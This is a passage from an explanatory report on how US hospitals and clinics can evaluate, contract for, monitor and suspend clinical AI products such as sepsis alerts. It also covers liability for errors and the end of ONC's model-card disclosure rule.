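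A buyer could have questioned the claim with simple arithmetic. To be 95% sure that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A figure that low almost certainly depends on automated checking or extrapolation from a smaller sample. Either may be legitimate, but the hospital needs to know which one the company used and what it counted as "severe".

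Paxton brought the case under a consumer protection law against deceptive business practices, not under medical device law. Such a law can apply to products that the FDA mostly doesn't review, such as note-writing tools. But it can penalise only misleading claims, so a company that makes no claims about accuracy faces little risk under it.

### Who may be liable when an untested tool errs

Suppose a sepsis alert doesn't go off, a nurse takes that as reassurance, and the patient dies. In the US, the family could sue the clinicians, the hospital or the company that made the alert. Courts seem to have decided few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly have to reason from older rules.

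A court would judge clinicians by whether they gave the care a reasonable colleague would have given. The software's failure to warn them is a weak defence if the signs of sepsis were obvious, but a doctor who dismisses an alert that turns out to be right may also look careless. If the product is untested, clinicians have no good basis for deciding when to trust it.

The hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence and, in many states, can also be liable for its own, such as choosing unsuitable equipment. A hospital that never asked for an accuracy study would have trouble showing that it chose carefully. One that tested the alert, found poor results and kept using it could be worse off, since the family's lawyers could obtain the report. Ignorance is still a poor defence when many similar hospitals do test, though some managers may conclude that it is safer not to.

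The family could claim that the company sold a defective product or failed to warn of its limits. The company might reply that the clinicians made the decision, or that software isn't legally a product, a question on which courts have disagreed. The family would also need technical evidence held by the company. Federal law protects makers from many such claims if their device has premarket approval, but 510(k) clearance generally doesn't give this protection. Very few AI devices have premarket approval, so few companies can rely on it.

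The software contract can then affect how much of the cost the hospital and the seller each pay. It may limit the seller's liability to one year's fees. If the hospital pays the family $2 million and the annual fee is $200,000, the hospital can recover at most a tenth of its payment from the seller. Some contracts also require the hospital to cover the seller's losses.

The European Union is making it easier to bring claims against developers. Under a directive that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a court can presume that it was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The rules cover only products that companies place on the market after that date.

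### Should developers answer for performance?

In October 2026, provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices built on generative AI. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, Vaidya reports. The AHA (2026) sent its recommendations on 19 October. In an earlier letter, the AHA (2025) asked for risk-based standards for measuring how vendors' and developers' devices perform after hospitals start using them. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth organisations, also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*), along with measures that developers would welcome, including predetermined change control plans.

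Industry groups have not directly answered the point about liability, but their comments suggest dividing the work differently. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include health systems as well as developers, wants the FDA to judge a product's risk partly by whether a person reviews its output and how qualified that person is. On this view, a product's safety depends partly on how the hospital uses it. The Chamber also wants industry to help write evaluation standards. The technology trade group CTA says there are few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative AI after a hospital installs it. It favours partnerships between the FDA, developers and health care organisations over burdensome mandates.

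The providers are right that developers should be responsible for accuracy. A developer can test a product once at many hospitals, knows how it built the model, and can spread the cost over all its customers. A critical access hospital has none of these advantages. The providers also stand to gain, because moving responsibility to developers reduces their own legal risk.

Their argument is weaker for errors that arise inside the hospital. A developer can't be sure that every customer has matched its records to the model's inputs correctly, or that nurses respond to the alerts. A fair division would make the developer responsible for the model's accuracy under stated conditions and the hospital responsible for meeting them.

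In the AHA's survey, about half of the hospitals with AI said they used tools they had developed themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means modifying commercial models, for example by rewriting the instructions given to a language model. A hospital that does this is using a version the developer never tested.

The developer may in turn depend on another company's model. The FDA has asked for comments on a voluntary scheme in which suppliers of general-purpose models would give the agency confidential information about those models. The company that sells the medical device would still have to show that the device is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Hospitals would then at least know whom to ask for the evidence. But a startup that uses another company's model may know little more than the hospital about how the model was trained or when it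 will change.

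## How can a hospital or clinic check a product before and after buying it?

A hospital can check an AI product by measuring its own results without the product, asking the seller for specific studies, and running the product on its own patients without using the output in their care before it commits to a long contract. After buying, it has to keep measuring accuracy and give someone the authority to switch the product off. A small clinic can't do all of this alone, but it can ask the seller for the same studies and share the testing with others. Checks like these have caught faulty products, though nobody seems to have shown that patients are healthier in hospitals that do them.

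### Defining the problem first

Before it talks to a seller, a hospital should write down what is going wrong and how often. Suppose a hospital treats 800 patients with sepsis a year, and 200 of them get antibiotics late. Staff review 100 of the late cases and find that in 70 of them a doctor had suspected sepsis in time, but the drug arrived late. A sepsis alert could then help in only about 60 late cases a year, and a faster pharmacy might do more good for less money.

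The same figures give the hospital a baseline. If it doesn't know how many patients died or got late treatment before the alert was introduced, it can't tell whether anything improved. It should also decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the price, because people who have spent months installing a product tend to judge it favorably.

The people who will work with a product should help choose it. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the non-profit patient-safety organisation ECRI, made this point at a conference in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A surgeon can explain what a new system would make possible, but an anaesthetist may see that it leaves no room to work. For a sepsis alert, the hospital should ask the nurses who would have to respond to it.

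### Questions for the seller

In September 2025, the Joint Commission (the main accreditor of US hospitals) and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance for health care organisations that use AI. It advises buyers to ask how the seller tested the product for its intended use and checked it for bias, and whether the seller will validate or adjust the product on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients.

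A buyer should ask narrower questions than these, because a seller can answer general ones with a brochure. The answers below are invented examples about a sepsis alert.

| Question | Good answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did you study? | Version 2.3, which is the one you would install, with the same settings | "Our technology", or a version the company no longer sells |
| Which patients did you study? | Every adult admitted to four named hospitals in six months, with results by age, sex and type of ward | 10,000 selected records, half of them from patients with sepsis |
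| Who ran the study, and who paid? | University researchers who published their plan first; we paid but had no control over the results | Our own data team, in a report we can't share |
| What did you compare the product with? | Usual care in the same hospitals, including the screening that nurses already did | Nothing, or an old score that few hospitals use |
| How early do the alerts arrive? | Half come at least three hours before anyone orders antibiotics or cultures | "Up to 12 hours earlier" |
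| What happened to the patients? | Deaths within 90 days in a randomised trial, with the confidence interval, or "We haven't measured that" | Staff like it, or antibiotics came faster and "saved lives" |
| What has changed since the study? | A dated list of updates, with test results for each | "The product is always improving" |
| Where has it done badly? | Two hospitals where accuracy fell, the reasons, and whom to call there | "We aren't aware of any problems" |

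A buyer who doesn't know which version of the product was tested, or on which patients, can't interpret the seller's other answers, so a seller who is vague about either has not provided usable evidence. "We haven't measured that" is a good answer to a question about patient outcomes if it's true. A hospital could still reasonably buy software that only measures the size of the heart after hearing that answer. If it bought a ward alert, though, it would have to test the effect on patients itself, so it should ask for a lower price.

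Buyers can check many of the seller's answers. They can look for the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, read the FDA's summary of the device, and see whether the version number in the published paper matches the one the seller gave. If the seller's best evidence is confidential, the hospital can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement. If the seller still won't share it, the hospital should treat the evidence as missing.

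Schabacker advises buyers to ask who else uses a device, whether those hospitals have similar patients and working conditions, and whether anyone independent has assessed it. His example of a relevant difference is skin colour, which can change how well a medical technology performs. The seller will naturally suggest its happiest customers as references, so a buyer should also ask to speak to a customer that stopped using the product.

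### The disclosure rule that ends in December 2026

A federal rule has let some US buyers get part of this information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certifying electronic records software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, makers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to show users 31 facts about the tool, which ONC calls source attributes.

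Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main items: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plan for maintaining it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds out-of-scope uses. Makers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

*Taking a closer look at ONC's AI transparency regulations* (2024) quotes a broad definition of a predictive tool, which covers technology that learns relationships from training data and then supports decisions with a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis score qualifies. Tools based directly on published evidence needed only 13 attributes.

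ONC removed the requirements for predictive tools in a final rule released on 26 October 2026, and the change takes effect on 28 December. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026) gives the aims as reducing the burden on developers and supporting innovation. ONC had proposed a much more sweeping overhaul of certification in December 2025, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026). But *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final version still eliminates the disclosures, often called model cards.

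ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. Clinicians probably ignored the cards, but a large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the people who buy and oversee software. The argument about the FDA is weak because many of the tools fall outside device law.

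The rule had always offered limited protection. It required companies to disclose how well a tool performed but set no minimum standard, and it applied to makers of certified records software, so a startup with a separate product might not be covered. Hospitals can save copies of the existing cards before 28 December. They can also require the same 31 items in new contracts, as Nonalgorithmic suggests, and ask for them again with every update.

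### A silent run on local patients

Suppose a seller claims that its sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A hospital tests the claim on 1,000 admissions, 50 of them with sepsis, in a silent run that hides the alerts from clinicians. At those rates, the alert should raise about 95 false alarms among the 950 admissions without sepsis and catch about 40 of the 50 cases, but it catches only 25.

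| | Expected from the claim | Silent run |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 40 | 25 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 10 | 25 |
| False alerts | 95 | 95 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 21% |

Chance can't plausibly explain this result. With 25 of 50 cases caught, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 37% to 63%, which excludes 80%. An alert with a true sensitivity of 80% would catch 25 or fewer of 50 cases only about twice in a million tests.

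If the shortfall had been smaller, with 36 cases caught, the interval would run from 58% to 83%, and the hospital would need more patients to know whether the claim was wrong. Even if the alert had caught exactly 40, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 67% to 89%. A silent run of this size is therefore good for detecting a badly exaggerated claim but can't confirm a true one very precisely.

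The hospital also has to look for sepsis in patients the alert didn't flag. If reviewers check only the 120 alerts, they will identify the false ones but find none of the 25 missed cases. Checking a random 100 of the 880 unflagged patients would find only about three of them. A better method is to apply a computer rule for sepsis to all 1,000 records, then have doctors who can't see the scores review the cases it finds.

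The hospital should also check the time of each alert. If doctors had already ordered antibiotics or cultures for 15 of the 25 patients, the alert gave useful warning for only 10. Staff would have had to answer 12 alerts for each useful one.

Before rejecting the product, the hospital should check that it installed the software correctly. Staff can compare the values the software received with those in the chart for about 30 patients. Emory, for instance, found through a silent test that missing vital signs were reaching the model as zeros. If staff find such a fault, they should fix it and repeat the run on new patients. The seller may suggest lowering the alert threshold instead. This would catch more cases but cause more false alarms, so the hospital should count both, again on new patients.

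A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year will see 1,000 in less than three weeks. A small rural hospital may need a year.

### Contract terms

A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs the main contract, so it should first sign a short agreement that covers only the silent run and wait for the results before going further.

To measure accuracy, the hospital needs a record of every score the product gives its patients, with the time, inputs and version number, in a form its staff can analyse without the seller's help. The contract should also let the hospital share its results with other hospitals. Some sellers may resist this, but without it each hospital has to discover the same fault on its own.

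Patient data also goes to the seller, so the Joint Commission and CHAI suggest a contract that lists the permitted uses, limits the data to the minimum needed, forbids attempts to re-identify patients, and gives the hospital the right to audit the seller. They also advise hospitals to consider who may use the product's outputs and local performance figures, and who may make money from the data.

The seller should give notice, perhaps 30 days, before it changes the model, the threshold or a language model it rents from another company. The notice should include the new version number and test results. The hospital needs the right to postpone an update, or to go back to the old version if the new one does worse on its patients. If the FDA has approved a change control plan for the product, the hospital should ask for a copy to see which updates to expect.

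A performance guarantee needs to allow for chance. If a contract requires a sepsis alert to catch at least 80% of cases in a test of 50, an alert with a true sensitivity of exactly 80% would fail about 42% of the time, so a sensible seller would probably reject that term. A fairer contract would fail the alert only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is below 80%, which happens when it catches 34 or fewer of the 50 cases.

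| True sensitivity | Chance of failing the fairer test |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 60% | 90% |

More than half of the products that actually catch only 70% of cases would still pass this test, so a hospital that cares about a shortfall of that size should require more than 50 cases. The contract also has to say how the hospital will decide who had sepsis and whether late alerts count, because otherwise the two sides can dispute any result.

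The hospital should be able to end the contract without a penalty if the product fails the guarantee or the seller withholds information it promised. The hospital should then keep its logs, and the seller should return or delete the patient data. The hospital should also keep its earlier method of screening for sepsis in working order, because it can't easily leave if staff can no longer work without the product.

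### Introducing the product in stages

A product that passes the silent run should go to a few wards first. If the hospital chooses the order of the wards at random, it can fairly compare the wards using the product with those still waiting. Staff need to know what an alert means, which patients the product was not designed for, and what to do if it stops working.

In the first weeks, the hospital should record how many alerts staff answer, how long staff take to respond and what treatment follows. If nurses on three wards ignore most of the alerts, installing the product on 30 wards will not help. The hospital should first find out whether the alerts are wrong, late or going to the wrong person.

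### Monitoring it afterwards

The number of alerts is easy to monitor because nobody has to review a diagnosis. Suppose the product flagged 120 of the 1,000 patients in the silent run, and the hospital has 1,000 admissions a month. If the count varied only by chance, it would usually fall between about 100 and 140 a month. If it jumps to 170, something has probably changed, such as the software version, the laboratory's equipment or the way nurses record vital signs.

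A fall in sensitivity takes longer to detect. If it drops from 80% to 70%, a hospital with 50 sepsis cases a month needs nearly three months of cases to have an 80% chance of noticing. By then the alert will have missed about 14 patients it would previously have caught. Hospitals therefore have good reason to demand notice of updates instead of waiting for the figures to change.

Joint Commission and CHAI recommend checking tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and using a hospital's existing quality and safety teams where possible. They don't give sample sizes, accuracy limits or intervals between checks, so each hospital has to choose its own. A reasonable schedule for a sepsis alert would be monthly counts, a quarterly review of diagnoses and an extra check after each update. The AHA notes that recalls of AI devices tend to come early, so the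 first year deserves the closest attention.

The hospital should also check how well clinicians catch the software's mistakes. Schabacker points out that requiring a clinician to look at each X-ray doesn't measure how often that clinician catches a serious error. A hospital can measure this by having a second radiologist read a random sample of the X-rays without seeing the first reading or the software's marks.

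It also helps to record how often people overrule the software. Nonalgorithmic cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the total to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not. The software may be meant to pass doubtful requests to a person, so these weren't necessarily errors. But a hospital that saw a similar figure for its own software would know which decisions to review.

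### Stopping

Before launch, the hospital should decide who can overrule a single output, who can suspend the product across a ward, and who can decide that it is safe to restart. A nurse or doctor at the bedside needs to be able to overrule an output immediately. People who have seen what went wrong should decide whether to restart the product, and preferably the manager who bought it should not decide alone.

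It should also write down in advance what would lead it to suspend the product, because a hospital that has already paid for three years may otherwise keep delaying the decision. Examples are a serious injury to which the product contributed, an update that arrived without notice, or a quarterly review in which the whole confidence interval for sensitivity lies below the agreed level.

The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to treat harm and near misses involving AI like other patient-safety events, and to report them confidentially to an independent organisation that can warn others. ECRI, one such organisation, expanded its reporting network for medical-device problems to cover AI tools in August 2026. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with whoever submitted them. Staff can only report these events if they notice that the software was involved, and they often won't.

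### ECRI's plan to track devices in use

Hospitals may eventually also get figures from outside. On 18 November 2026, Schabacker said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use, and that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December.

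According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will form an advisory group of hospitals, recruit members until March 2027, and analyse 12 months of data from devices in use. It will publish its findings in evaluation reports and on interactive public dashboards.

This could be very useful to buyers, who could see how a device performs in places the seller didn't choose. But if the 12 months start only when recruitment ends, ECRI won't have a full year of data before about March 2028, so a hospital buying in 2027 should not count on it. The plan will probably cover only some of the more than 1,600 authorised devices, and hospitals that volunteer may be better than average at using AI. Because the plan concerns medical devices, it may also leave out note-writing tools and the decision support software that US law exempts.

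### Matching the effort to the risk

No hospital can run a full silent test of every program it buys. Joint Commission and CHAI suggest first considering how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. The table shows one way to apply this.

| Product | Before buying | After buying |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment scheduling | A short trial with the staff who book appointments | Review complaints twice a year |
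| Note-writing tool | Compare at least 100 notes with recordings of the consultations | Compare a sample every month and after each update |
| Software that marks scans | An external validation and a silent run on local scans | Have a second radiologist read a random sample |
| Sepsis alert | An external validation, a silent run with at least 50 sepsis cases, and a staged introduction | Count alerts monthly and review diagnoses quarterly |
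| Software that prescribes without a clinician's approval | A trial that followed patients | Have a clinician independently examine a random sample of patients |

A note-writing tool can still do serious harm, and a check of 100 notes is too small to find rare errors. But it will catch a tool that often invents symptoms, and two people can do it in about a week.

### What a small clinic can do

A practice with five doctors and no data staff can still ask the seller every question in the table. It should look for an independent study of the same version in similar clinics, because it can't do much to adjust a university hospital's results for its own setting. It can also ask a larger hospital nearby, or the network it belongs to, for results from that organization's silent run. Those results are most useful if the practice and the organization use the same records system and have similar patients.

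Small hospitals can pool their testing. Ten rural hospitals that each see 40 sepsis cases a year can together collect the 139 needed for a modestly precise test in about four months. But a pooled figure can hide a fault at one site. If one hospital records oxygen differently and the alert misses most of that hospital's cases, the average for all ten may barely change, so each hospital should still compare the software's inputs with about 30 charts.

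Some sellers provide dashboards that show how their product is performing, and the Joint Commission and CHAI mention these as one source of monitoring. A dashboard is better than nothing if a clinic has no alternative. But the seller decides what counts as a correct alert, so someone at the clinic should check a few cases by hand each month.

A small clinic can rarely rewrite a contract. It may do better by buying through a purchasing group, or by paying monthly so that it can leave at any time. If a product gives advice on diagnosis or treatment, and the clinic can't find independent evidence, a partner or a contract that is easy to leave, it should wait to buy.

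### Do these checks work?

Nobody seems to have compared patients' health between hospitals that follow such a procedure and hospitals that don't. Joint Commission and CHAI cite no evidence that their recommendations make care safer, and they state that the guidance isn't meant to validate the effectiveness of AI tools. They planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and, in 2026, a voluntary certification programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. Certification could show that a hospital has sensible policies, but the hospital's sepsis alert might still be inaccurate.

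The guidance also does not settle who is responsible for what. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) note in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is unclear in the US who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong.

There is better evidence that local tests find faults, as they did with Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan and Watson for Oncology in Denmark. But these cases don't show how reliable local testing is, because people are more likely to publish a test that found faults in a well-known product than one that found nothing or missed a problem.

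Testing a product locally before buying it can save a hospital money. If a test costs $30,000 and the product costs $200,000 a year for three years, or $600,000 in total, testing pays for itself when one test in 20 prevents a useless purchase. Few products have good evidence, so the chance of buying a useless one is probably higher than 1 in 20.
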